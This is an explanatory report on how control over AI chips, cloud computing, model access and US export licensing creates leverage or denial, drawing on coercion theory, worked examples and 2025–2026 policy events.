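# Leverage from control over AI chips, cloud computing and model access

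## Chips, cloud computing, model weights and export licences

Advanced AI depends on a small number of suppliers for the chips that train and run it, the data centres that house those chips, and the finished models. Governments and companies that control these supplies can grant access to them, attach conditions, or take access away. In July 2026 the US government, citing military cooperation and investment, gave the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and selected companies there licence-free access to advanced AI chips, under a rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). A month earlier it had ordered the AI developer Anthropic to deny foreign nationals its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic withdrew both from all users, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

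### Leverage and denial

Leverage is the ability of one actor (the sender) to change the behaviour of another (the target) by offering, conditioning or threatening access to something that the target needs and the sender controls. Denial means withholding a resource to keep the target weaker, whatever the target does.

Leverage and denial can look identical from outside, since in both cases an official refuses a shipment. If the target gave way, a sender using leverage would restore supply, while one practising denial would keep refusing. Leverage therefore requires the target to believe the sender's implied promise to restore supply, which is called the assurance. Leverage can also succeed through threat alone, whereas denial has no effect until the goods stop arriving. Both lose force when the target has a good substitute for what the sender supplies.

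US controls on Chinese companies include examples of each. In 2016 the Obama administration restricted exports to the telecoms company ZTE because it had re-exported goods to Iran in breach of US sanctions. ZTE settled with the Justice Department and regained its access in 2017. In December 2020 the Trump administration restricted SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to keep advanced chipmaking technology from supporting China's military modernisation. Steinfeld, in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, describes the SMIC decision as part of a shift towards hampering Chinese technology as an aim in itself. SMIC had no comparable way to regain its access, because the case against it rested on what it might be able to make rather than on a past offence. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, described the purpose of technology controls in terms that fit denial, saying they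 could "impose costs on adversaries and, over time, degrade their battlefield capabilities".

Officials can aim for both denial and leverage at once, and they can later trade away a control they first imposed for denial. A fall in a country's chip imports shows that denial is having some effect, but showing leverage requires evidence that the target did something, or stopped doing it, because of its access.

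### Four resources that a supplier can control

The first resource is the AI chip, a processor that carries out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. The US companies NVIDIA and AMD design most of the AI chips sold on the open market, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced designs. Huawei is the best-known Chinese supplier. Analysts still measure computing power in units of NVIDIA's H100, although it dates from 2022 and is no longer the newest chip.

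A data centre combines thousands of chips with power, cooling and networking. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle run some of the largest, and local companies run others. The host state, meaning the country where a data centre stands, has its own legal authority over the building and its operator, whoever supplied the chips.

Customers can also rent computing power remotely, without owning the chips or the building that houses them. The large cloud companies sell this remote access in several forms. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents mostly bare machines. Platform as a service adds managed tools, for example for training a model, and software as a service provides a finished application. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts reported Chinese remote access at 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would raise China's total access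 to advanced computing by about 60 per cent.

A trained model consists of its architecture and its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. API access is much narrower, because users send prompts to the provider's servers and receive answers but never see the weights. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply their strongest models this way, while several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish weights for anyone to download.

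### How US export licensing works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. An export licence is BIS's permission to ship or transfer a controlled item to a given recipient. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

BIS gives each item on its Commerce Control List a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made items if the manufacturer used US technology, software or equipment. Steinfeld explains that this is how chip controls came to cover many suppliers outside the United States. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need a US licence before it is exported to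 a third country.

BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to the count in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The chip rules treat Macau the same way. They also depend on corporate ownership, so they still cover a Singapore subsidiary whose parent company is in Beijing. Exporters can use more exceptions for countries in Group A:5, which the UAE joined in July 2026.

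When an exporter applies for a required licence, officials follow a review policy that sets their starting point. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant overcomes that presumption. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts, and under a presumption of approval, they grant it unless they find a reason not to. In its chip rule of October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) set a presumption of denial for Macau, Group D:5 and companies headquartered in either, and a presumption of approval for the other destinations that needed a licence. The policy also affects how many companies apply, because they are less likely to do so when they expect a refusal. BIS therefore expected about 100 more applications a year when it moved some chips for China to case-by-case review in January 2026.

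Licence exceptions let an exporter ship a controlled item without an individual licence if the transaction meets set conditions. One of them, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers a range of military and civilian goods for trusted destinations. The Entity List, by contrast, names companies and other organisations for which exporters need licences that they might not need for another organisation in the same city. ZTE and SMIC were both on the list.

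BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for named items, without issuing a general rule, by sending it an is-informed letter. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, these letters are usually confidential notices about particular customers with possible links to weapons of mass destruction, and they often precede wider public restrictions. The journal called the breadth of the June 2026 letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

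This system was developed for goods and fits services and files less well. The law does define "export" broadly enough that a company in the United States makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, with that person's home country as the destination. But BIS treated cloud services as outside its controls in advisory opinions from 2009 onwards, as IAPS notes. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them in nearby countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

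BIS moved against this practice in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Group D:5 countries. The licence applies to the chips, based on how the operator uses them, and not to the rental contract. Chips already abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already covered such arrangements, which surprised much of the industry. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the agency explicit authority over remote access.

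Model weights had their own entry on the control list for less than two years. The Biden administration created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and models. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, and the November 2026 rule removed the entry, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department had no enforceable list entry for Anthropic's models, so it used a letter to restrict the company. Lawyers still dispute whether answering a foreign user's prompt counts as an export.

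### Total processing performance

To decide which chips are advanced enough to control, BIS relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 follows an industry convention that counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS usually matches the speed on a manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the larger input to the multiplication. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting values.

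Datasheets need some care, because many chips run faster on "sparse" data, in which they can skip some of the zeros. The legal definition uses only the slower, dense rate. For the SXM version of the H100, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. An H100 datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) has a footnote explaining that such figures assume sparsity and are half as large without it. The dense rate is therefore 1,979 trillion operations per second, or 989.5 MacTOPS, and the calculation is:

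TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The H100 has the same total processing performance (TPP) at 16 bits as at 8, because it runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. Its TPP is more than three times 4,800, the level that was enough on its own to bring a chip under the main part of entry 3A090 in 2023. The November 2026 rule applies the same measure to whole buildings and covers those above 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s.

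TPP measures only peak arithmetic speed. The later H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but considerably higher memory bandwidth, which helps a great deal when running large models. BIS therefore set a ceiling on memory bandwidth as well as TPP in its January 2026 policy change.

### A dial with many settings

Officials can tighten or loosen export controls by degrees without a new law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments before it makes a rule. BIS also hears appeals against its own licence refusals, and courts tend to defer to the government on national security. Other agencies did not review the June letter to Anthropic. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that no such review was necessary.

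President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy NVIDIA's H200, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. It also capped total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen its own remote users.

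Other decisions have depended on the recipient or the date. Two weeks after the first letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Secretary lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Two AI companies in the UAE have until 6 April 2027 to become US companies, or they must apply to keep their approved status. BIS can also leave a rule in place without enforcing it. For about eighteen months, the regulations contained a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips that the agency enforced only for certain countries and companies.

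This flexibility helps a sender reward small concessions or punish small offences. But officials can reverse a setting as quickly as they chose it, so a target that complies has little assurance beyond their word that its access will last.

### Control by contract

Companies can also restrict access through contracts and terms of service. A cloud provider or model developer typically specifies which countries it serves, which uses it forbids and when it may suspend an account. It can turn a customer away, reduce a usage limit or close an account without government approval, although it loses the revenue and may face a claim for breach of contract. A chipmaker has less control over hardware it has already sold, but it can refuse the next order and withhold software updates or technical support.

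Government control over access to AI models often works through the companies that run them. The Commerce Department could not turn off Fable 5 or Mythos 5 itself, and its order took effect because Anthropic stopped serving them. The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans as well.

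## Theories of when control over access changes behaviour

A supplier that threatens to cut off a customer does not always get what it wants. Social scientists have studied why since the 1940s, mostly in trade, aid, banking and war. Their theories concern access in general, so they also apply to chips and AI models. They are about what the customer would lose without access, and what the customer expects the supplier to do if it yields or refuses.

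### Dependence on a trading partner

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which drew on Nazi Germany's trade with central and south-eastern Europe. His "influence effect" is the power a state gains when interrupting trade would hurt its partner more than itself. A country is more dependent on its partner when it would struggle to find another supplier or buyer. He argued that Germany did not need a deliberate plan to gain this power, because it arises in ordinary trade between large and small countries. Other economists ignored the book at the time, as Eichengreen recounts in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*.

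Hirschman never calculated how well countries could replace one another, and most later researchers used trade volumes as a stand-in. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, modelled replacement directly. They took a table of trade among 80 economies and 50 industries, cut the links between one pair of countries at a time, and let buyers and sellers re-route part of their business at fixed prices. In the median pair, one country's loss, as a share of its economy, is more than four times the other's. In a break with the United States, Canada or Mexico would lose about a tenth of its economic activity, while the United States would lose about one per cent or less. These are short-run losses from ending nearly all trade between two countries, so they do not carry over to a ban on a single product such as AI chips. They also measure only the capacity to do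 harm, and a badly harmed country may still refuse to give in.

*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) uses bargaining theory to argue that even very lopsided dependence may bring no political influence. A supplier in a strong position can already use it to charge a higher price. If it also wants a political concession, it has to offer better terms in return. Such a deal makes sense only if the supplier prefers the concession to the money it gives up, and the customer prefers the money to withholding the concession. A large state that has already set its tariffs to extract the most from its trading partners therefore has no economic advantage left to exchange for political concessions. By the same reasoning, the more a customer pays for chips, the less it loses when supply stops.

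### Threats and assurances

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop someone from starting something, from compellence, which aims to make someone act. Someone making a deterrent threat can announce it and wait, but compelling a target often means starting the punishment and continuing until the target gives way. The punishment must therefore be one that the party imposing it can tolerate for that long. Compellence also requires a deadline and a clear demand, because a target told to "go back" needs to know how far.

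In June 1945, French forces occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and France intended to annex it. In one of Schelling's examples, President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it left the valley. The threat worked. The French army depended completely on those supplies, Truman could easily check whether it had left, and he had little reason to keep an ally short afterwards.

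Schelling also argued that every threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" gives the other person a choice only if the speaker won't shoot when they stop. Such an assurance is harder to give with compellence, because a target that retreats one mile has no proof that the sender will not demand a second.

*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes, describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more severe and believable tend to make the assurance that compliance will prevent punishment less believable. A sender may tie several demands to one punishment, so that conceding on one brings no relief. South Africa's leaders refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they signed. A sender's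 allies or legislators may also want more than it does and punish the target themselves. A concession can also reveal past misconduct that prompts new demands.

Extreme dependence on a supplier need not lead to compliance, as the US oil embargo on Japan in 1941 shows. The United States had supplied about 80 per cent of Japan's oil. Japan's ambassador offered significant concessions in August, and President Roosevelt responded with two more conditions. In November, when the ambassador was again ready to comply, Roosevelt added ten demands. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and they chose war. Japan's militarist government had other motives for fighting, so the lack of assurance that compliance would end the embargo is only part of the explanation.

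In a much smaller example, the WannaCry attack of 2017, hackers locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 per computer. After a week, about 300 victims had paid. Many victims doubted that paying would restore their files, although some presumably had backups and did not need to pay.

### A condition for compliance

A single inequality can combine dependence, threats and assurances. Let V be the value to the target of access, S the value of the best substitute, and K the target's loss from the concession that the sender demands. Let r be the chance of a cut-off if the target refuses, and c the chance if it complies.

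If the target refuses, it can expect rS + (1 − r)V. If it complies, it can expect cS + (1 − c)V, minus K. Complying is the better choice when:

(r − c) × (V − S) > K

The left-hand side is the largest concession that the target would find worth making. The numbers below are invented to show how the condition works.

| Case | r | c | V | S | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 4.2 |
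| Better substitute | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Weaker assurance | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 1.8 |

In the starting case, the target gets 5.2 from refusing and 9.4 from complying, before subtracting what it loses by making the concession. It would therefore accept a demand if that loss were 3 but reject one if the loss were 5.

When the substitute improves from 4 to 8, the target loses only 2 instead of 6 from a cut-off, and the largest concession the sender can extract falls to 1.4. Even if the sender were certain to punish refusal and its assurance were perfect, that limit would rise only to 2.

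When the chance of a cut-off despite compliance rises to 0.5, access is as valuable as before, but compliance does much less to protect it. Making punishment certain would not make up the difference, because the largest concession would rise only to 3.0. If the chance of a cut-off despite compliance rose to 0.8, the target would have no reason to concede anything. The sender could still weaken the target by denying it access, but would have no leverage over it.

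The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 may have had this kind of effect. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. These users had done nothing to cause the cut-off, so other customers had reason to raise their estimate of c.

### What a cut-off costs the sender

Refusing to supply a customer also hurts the sender. Its companies lose sales, rivals may take over the market, and allies who wanted the goods may resent the decision. A target that knows this may doubt the threat. If it puts the chance of punishment at 0.3 instead of 0.8, the largest concession it would make in the starting case drops from 4.2 to 1.2.

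These costs can also help the sender. A sender that accepts visible losses early in a dispute shows that it is serious, because a bluffer would try to avoid them. A supplier that loses money during an embargo also has a reason to end it once the target complies, which makes its assurance that supply will return easier to believe. If a cut-off costs the sender little, or the sender welcomes it as a way to weaken a rival, the target will readily believe the threat but have little reason to believe the assurance.

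### Rewards and punishments of equal size

Whether a measure counts as a reward or a punishment depends on what the target expected, as Baldwin argued in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971). A $100 bonus disappoints a worker who expected $200. Likewise, a licence to buy advanced chips is a reward for a company that expected to get none. Once the company relies on regular shipments, refusing to renew the licence becomes a punishment. A sender can also create a reward by cutting off supply and then offering to restore it. Schelling treated that sequence as a single compellent threat, whereas Baldwin thought it clearer to describe it as a punishment followed by a promise.

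The inequality treats rewards and punishments alike, because it includes only the difference between complying and refusing. Baldwin objected to this kind of accounting because people may react differently to a promise of $100 than to the threat of a $100 fine. He suggested that threats tend to provoke fear and resistance, and to damage cooperation on other issues and in later years. They also give the target a reason to hide its non-compliance, so the sender has to spend more on monitoring. Rewards also have a drawback, because a sender known for buying off opponents encourages others to make trouble.

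When a promise works, the sender also has to bear the expense of the reward, whereas a threat that works does not have to be carried out. Chip licences fit this last contrast poorly, because a licence granted as a reward brings revenue to the sender's companies, and the drawback for the sender is the security risk. Baldwin called all these differences between threats and promises tentative hypotheses, drawn partly from research outside politics.

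### Chokepoints and surveillance

Hirschman looked at pairs of countries, but a state can also gain power from its position in a wider network. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, studied networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off (what they call the chokepoint effect) or collect information about what passes through it (the panopticon effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponised interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

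Hubs tend to persist because many services become more useful as more people join, and a challenger has to persuade many users to move at the same time. Farrell and Newman expect the imbalances hubs create to last, at least in the short to medium term, whereas earlier scholars, including Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected them to shrink as alternatives developed. Farrell and Newman do not apply their argument to commodities that many suppliers sell without shared infrastructure.

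Controlling a hub also requires legal authority and suitable institutions at home. In the financial messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments, the United States and its allies could both monitor activity and exclude others. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for demanding that they exclude whole countries. The distinction matters for AI models because lawyers still dispute how far existing export law covers them.

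In the compliance condition, a chokepoint lowers S because the alternatives are poor. Surveillance widens the gap between r and c because it helps the sender distinguish a target that complied from one that only claimed to. A sender that could not tell them apart would have to treat both alike and would have no leverage.

### Why repeated use encourages substitutes

A target can prepare for the next demand by improving its alternatives. If the sender in the starting case always demands the largest concession it can get, the target ends up no better off than if it had refused, with an expected value of 5.2 each time. A substitute worth 8 would raise this to 8.4. If that substitute costs 10 to build, the investment is worthwhile for a target that expects four demands, but not for a target that expects only one or two.

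This calculation would change if the sender could bind itself never to demand a concession costing more than 1. The target would then get 8.4 each time with the poor substitute and 8.8 with the good one, so it would take 25 demands to recover the cost of building the good substitute.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a full model of the world economy. Each country first decides how far to subsidise domestic alternatives and restrict foreign inputs. A dominant country, the hegemon, then threatens to withhold its own inputs. It can demand only as much as its targets would lose by going without them, so it benefits when the alternatives to its inputs are poor. Economies of scale make a global system efficient, but they also leave smaller rivals underdeveloped, which adds to the hegemon's power.

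In the simplest version of their model, which concerns financial services, every country cuts itself off from the hegemon completely. All of them end up worse off than if there were neither coercion nor defences against it. The hegemon can do better by accepting rules that limit its coercion, because other countries then have less reason to leave. This version assumes identical countries and only a few industries, and the paper presents the complete break-up as a stark illustration.

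Clayton and colleagues also find that a supplier's power rises steeply as it approaches full control of an input. A standard economic calculation shows why. If buyers can switch between suppliers with moderate ease (an elasticity of substitution of 3), losing a supplier with a market share of s multiplies the cost of the input by 1/√(1 − s). Losing a supplier with 75 per cent of the market doubles the cost, while losing one with 85 per cent multiplies it by about 2.6 and losing one with 95 per cent by about 4.5. A fairly small alternative supplier can therefore remove much of the dominant supplier's power. The calculation assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand without raising their prices, which is often unrealistic for advanced chips.

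### Adversaries and allies

Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), explains why the same threat can work on an ally and fail with an adversary. An adversary expects more disputes with the sender, and giving way now may weaken it in the next one and earn it a reputation for yielding. An ally worries less about both. In the starting case, an ally would make a concession that meant a loss of 3. An adversary that expected the concession to lose it another 2 in future would face a total loss of 5, and would refuse.

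A government is more willing to bear the cost of sanctions against an adversary than against an ally, because it expects more conflict with the adversary and may see the adversary's losses as a gain. Governments therefore tend to impose sanctions on adversaries, which are the least likely to make large concessions. Allies may give way before any sanctions start, so those successes are easy to overlook.

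### Predictions to test against the evidence

According to *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026), Baldwin in his later work judged economic pressure against what would have happened without it and against the sender's other options, because targets almost never comply in full. A partial concession can therefore be a success, but a government that joins an agreement it already wanted has conceded nothing.

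If the compliance condition is broadly right, targets should concede less as their substitutes improve, even if the threat stays the same. Targets that have seen a sender break its word, or that face several demands at once, should ask for guarantees such as long licences or fixed contract terms. Many successes should come at the threat stage, because a target that finds compliance worthwhile has reason to comply before it loses access. Allies should concede more than adversaries when both stand to lose the same amount. Under the theory of fragmentation, a public cut-off should also lead even countries it did not target to spend more on alternatives.

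Evidence could also count against the condition itself. If a target with poor substitutes and a credible assurance still refuses a concession it could easily make, some other factor must be affecting its decision.

### What the models leave out

The inequality treats each side as one decision-maker, but the people who decide are often not the ones who bear the losses. In a follow-up paper on whom to coerce, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compare pressure on companies with pressure on governments. A company considers only its own cost of complying, so a sender may obtain something of great value from it with little pressure. Pressure on the government loses part of this advantage but may reach companies that the sender has little direct leverage over. In a country that depends on foreign chips, a data centre operator might accept conditions that the country's defence ministry would reject.

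Senders are also divided internally, and targets know that a president may promise access that the legislature or a later administration then withdraws. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* recounts that Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 only after US legislation had restricted Congress's ability to interfere with sanctions relief.

Each side can also misjudge the other. A target decides based on its own beliefs about r and c, which may differ widely from what the sender intends. Baldwin noted that many Americans thought of their foreign aid as a reward while many recipients did not, and that senders tend to overestimate their chances of success.

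Leaders may reject a deal that would leave their country better off because accepting it would look weak. Baldwin observed that it was unthinkable for President Johnson to offer to buy back the US Navy ship *Pueblo* after North Korea seized it in 1968.

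## Why it matters whether the resource is fixed, movable or copyable

A target's loss in a cut-off depends partly on what it already holds. A company that owns 10,000 chips can keep using them after its supplier stops selling, but one that rents them loses access to all of them when the provider closes its account. Two customers with the same need for a product can therefore face very different threats.

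### Five kinds of access

The table compares five resources by what happens when someone decides to end the target's access.

| Resource | Who can withdraw it | How fast | Can it be moved or copied? | What the target keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre building and its power supply | The host state, the power company or the operator | Hours to switch off, much longer to seize through the courts | Neither | If a foreign operator leaves: the site, the power connection and whatever equipment stays behind |
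| Delivered chip | Usually nobody at a distance, though the supplier can refuse the next order | Over years, as the chips age | Moved, but not copied | The chip, for as long as it works |
| Rented computing power | The cloud provider, or a government that can give it orders | The same day | The customer can move its work to another provider with spare capacity | Data and models that it has also stored elsewhere |
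| Model used through an API | The developer, or a government that can give it orders | The same day | Users can switch models but cannot copy this one | Past answers, and software that it can adapt to another model |
| Downloaded weights | Nobody | Never | Both, at almost no cost | The model, but not later versions |

Rented computing power and API access are the easiest to withdraw because customers need the supplier's cooperation for every hour of use. Users can keep running weights they have downloaded without the supplier's help, so the supplier can only withhold its next model. China may be preparing to do so. Its government announced draft export controls in 2026 that could signal a retreat from open-weight models, according to Vivek Chilukuri of the think tank CNAS.

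The five resources also depend on one another. A smuggler can carry an H100 across a border, but the chip can run only in a building with enough power and cooling. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) adds network delay and reliability to the constraints on where computing can take place.

A target that loses one form of access may be able to use another. Foreign Policy's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023) pointed out that buyers barred from AI chips could smuggle them, rent computing power legally or adapt an open model. The value of the best substitute, S in the compliance condition, therefore depends on all five resources, and banning one of them may do little to lower S.

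### Chips compared with cloud computing

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), written as advice to BIS, compares a government's control over exported chips with its control over rented ones. The comparison covers the country, the user, the use and the ability to change the terms later.

A government can choose which country chips are first delivered to and check the first buyer, but it cannot check later buyers or directly control resale. Once the chips have left, it cannot see what they are doing or change the terms. A cloud provider can refuse customers from particular countries, check customers' identities repeatedly and end their access at any time. It also knows how much computing power each customer uses, because it bills for usage.

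The bill is only a rough guide to the customer's purpose. A very large job may be training a powerful model, but its size does not show what the model is for. Customers can also split a job among several providers so that none of them sees its full size. Heim and Egan therefore proposed that providers verify their largest customers, watch for patterns in smaller purchases and refuse companies on the Entity List. They advised against banning whole countries because they expected bans to push customers to less regulated providers and encourage China to develop its own capabilities.

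Heim and Egan's conclusion that nobody can influence a chip after export applies best to buyers that run their own chips. An American cloud company that runs chips abroad still has to obey the US government. Heim and Egan also did not consider controls built into the chips themselves, which were still a subject of research.

The features that make cloud access easy to control also make it risky to depend on. If a supplier breaks a promise, a buyer still has its chips, but a cloud customer can lose access. A target that distrusts the sender therefore has reason to buy chips rather than rent them, and to download model weights rather than use an API, even if it pays more or gets a weaker model. A sender that wants leverage prefers the target to rent chips and use an API.

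### Existing chips and future deliveries

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing capacity and plans to double it every year. If its supplier bans further sales, the company loses a fifth of its remaining capacity each year to breakdowns and ageing. The table uses these invented numbers to compare a sales ban with the end of a rental of the same capacity.

| Time after the cut-off | Planned capacity | After a sales ban | After the end of a rental |
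|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| One month | 106 | 98 | 0 |
| One year | 200 | 80 | 0 |
| Two years | 400 | 64 | 0 |

After a year, the sales ban leaves the company with 80 units instead of 200. Only 20 of the missing 120 are capacity it used to have, and the other 100 are growth that did not happen. In a one-month dispute, the ban reduces the company's planned capacity by about 7 per cent, whereas ending the rental removes all of it. A sales ban is therefore a weak threat for a chip supplier that wants a quick concession. The supplier may have to give up sales for a year or more before the ban does serious harm, and the target can use that time to look for substitutes.

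Doubling every year is a modest assumption by recent standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. In October 2026, it reported that new capacity was doubling every nine months. The faster the rest of the industry grows, the further a company under a sales ban falls behind, even if all its chips keep working.

A loss of a fifth each year is probably too high for breakdowns alone. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites a study of the Titan supercomputer, where more than 95 per cent of the best-cooled graphics chips survived for three years. At that rate, the company would still have at least 95 units after three years, while the assumption in the table would leave it with 51. Goedecke acknowledges that newer chips use more power and may be less reliable. But the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed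 in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020.

Chips can become outdated before they break. Epoch AI measured how long after release developers kept using each of five chip designs, starting with NVIDIA's V100, to train models that were among the ten largest of their time. The median was 3.9 years, and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years.

An old chip can lose nearly all its value while it still works, according to *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University. If a data centre is short of power, its owner may earn several times as much by using the same electricity to run newer chips. But old chips may be the best that a company under a sales ban can get, in which case they remain worth running.

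The zeros in the rental column apply when the customer cannot rent elsewhere. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If one of them closes a customer's account, the customer can try the others. If the US government ordered all five to close it, the customer would have far fewer alternatives.

### Specific assets and hostages

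Economists call an investment a specific asset if it is worth much more within one business relationship than outside it. *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) gives the example of Fisher Body, which greatly expanded its capacity to make car bodies for General Motors in 1919. If General Motors had stopped buying, Fisher could not have switched that capacity to other carmakers quickly or cheaply. So once Fisher had spent the money, General Motors could demand better terms. Economists call such a demand a hold-up.

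A supplier is more willing to take this risk if the customer also has something to lose. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, used the word "hostage" for something a customer pledges in this way, and used a simple model to show why a customer may gain by offering one. Suppose a supplier must first spend 10 on equipment that has no other use, and then 20 to make the product. The customer orders before it knows how much the product will be worth to it, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and it can cancel without paying.

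The factory has to charge about 35.5 to break even, because each cancelled order leaves it with useless equipment and no income. If the customer posts a bond of 10 that the factory keeps after a cancellation, the price falls to 30. The customer then takes delivery whenever the product is worth more than 20 to it, since it would lose the bond by cancelling. This is efficient, because the product costs 20 to make once the factory has bought the equipment.

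A hostage creates a new risk that its holder will invent a breach of contract to keep it. Williamson imagined a king who loves two daughters equally and has to give one as a hostage. The king should offer the ugly one, because the holder has less reason to keep her. By this reasoning, a safe hostage is worth a lot to the side that gives it and little to the side that holds it.

A foreign-owned data centre is in effect a hostage, because the host state can seize it. Working AI chips make seizure more tempting, since the host may value them as much as the owner does. The risk is smaller if the data centre would soon run badly without the owner's engineers, software and spare parts. Encryption also helps because, as S&P Global notes, it makes data unreadable to anyone without authorisation. A host that seized the storage disks might be unable to use the models on them.

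The same investment can make the supplier's promises more believable. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) argues that credible commitments and credible threats both appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments. A company that has spent billions on a building abroad would lose much of that money if it stopped sending chips there. This gives the host some reason to expect further deliveries, a reason it would lack if the company only shipped chips to a local buyer.

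### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon described a similar problem between multinational companies and governments in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains his "obsolescing bargain". At first, the company can choose among several countries, so a government has to offer good terms to attract the investment. Once the company has built a mine, it cannot move the mine, and the government can raise taxes, add conditions or expropriate it. Local companies may also learn enough to replace the foreign one.

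Chile nationalised the copper mines of two American companies in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country and received nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no allies in Chile and received nothing. Canada had less success against foreign oil companies under its national energy programme. The companies moved drilling rigs out of the country, cancelled new investments and persuaded the US government to support them.

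Vernon's theory works less well in manufacturing, especially in high-technology industries. The Mexican government, for example, had the most power over foreign carmakers before they entered its market. The carmakers' position improved afterwards, as they built ties with local suppliers and customers and offered further technology. Eden and colleagues conclude from such cases that a company need not lose bargaining power if it can keep supplying new investment or technology that the host country wants.

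*Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* argues that international investment agreements now also protect companies from host governments that want to renegotiate. A company whose data centre is seized may receive compensation under such an agreement, but it would still be without the data centre in the meantime.

A data centre is partly fixed, like a mine, and partly dependent on new technology, like a car factory. Goedecke estimates that land, power, cooling and similar items account for about 30 to 50 per cent of spending, and server racks for the rest. In a $10 billion project, $3 billion to $5 billion would therefore go on things that mostly cannot be moved, which a host can tax or seize as it could a mine. The other $5 billion to $7 billion would go on equipment that the operator will want to replace within several years. The host then needs the chip supplier again, much as Mexico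 needed new technology from the carmakers.

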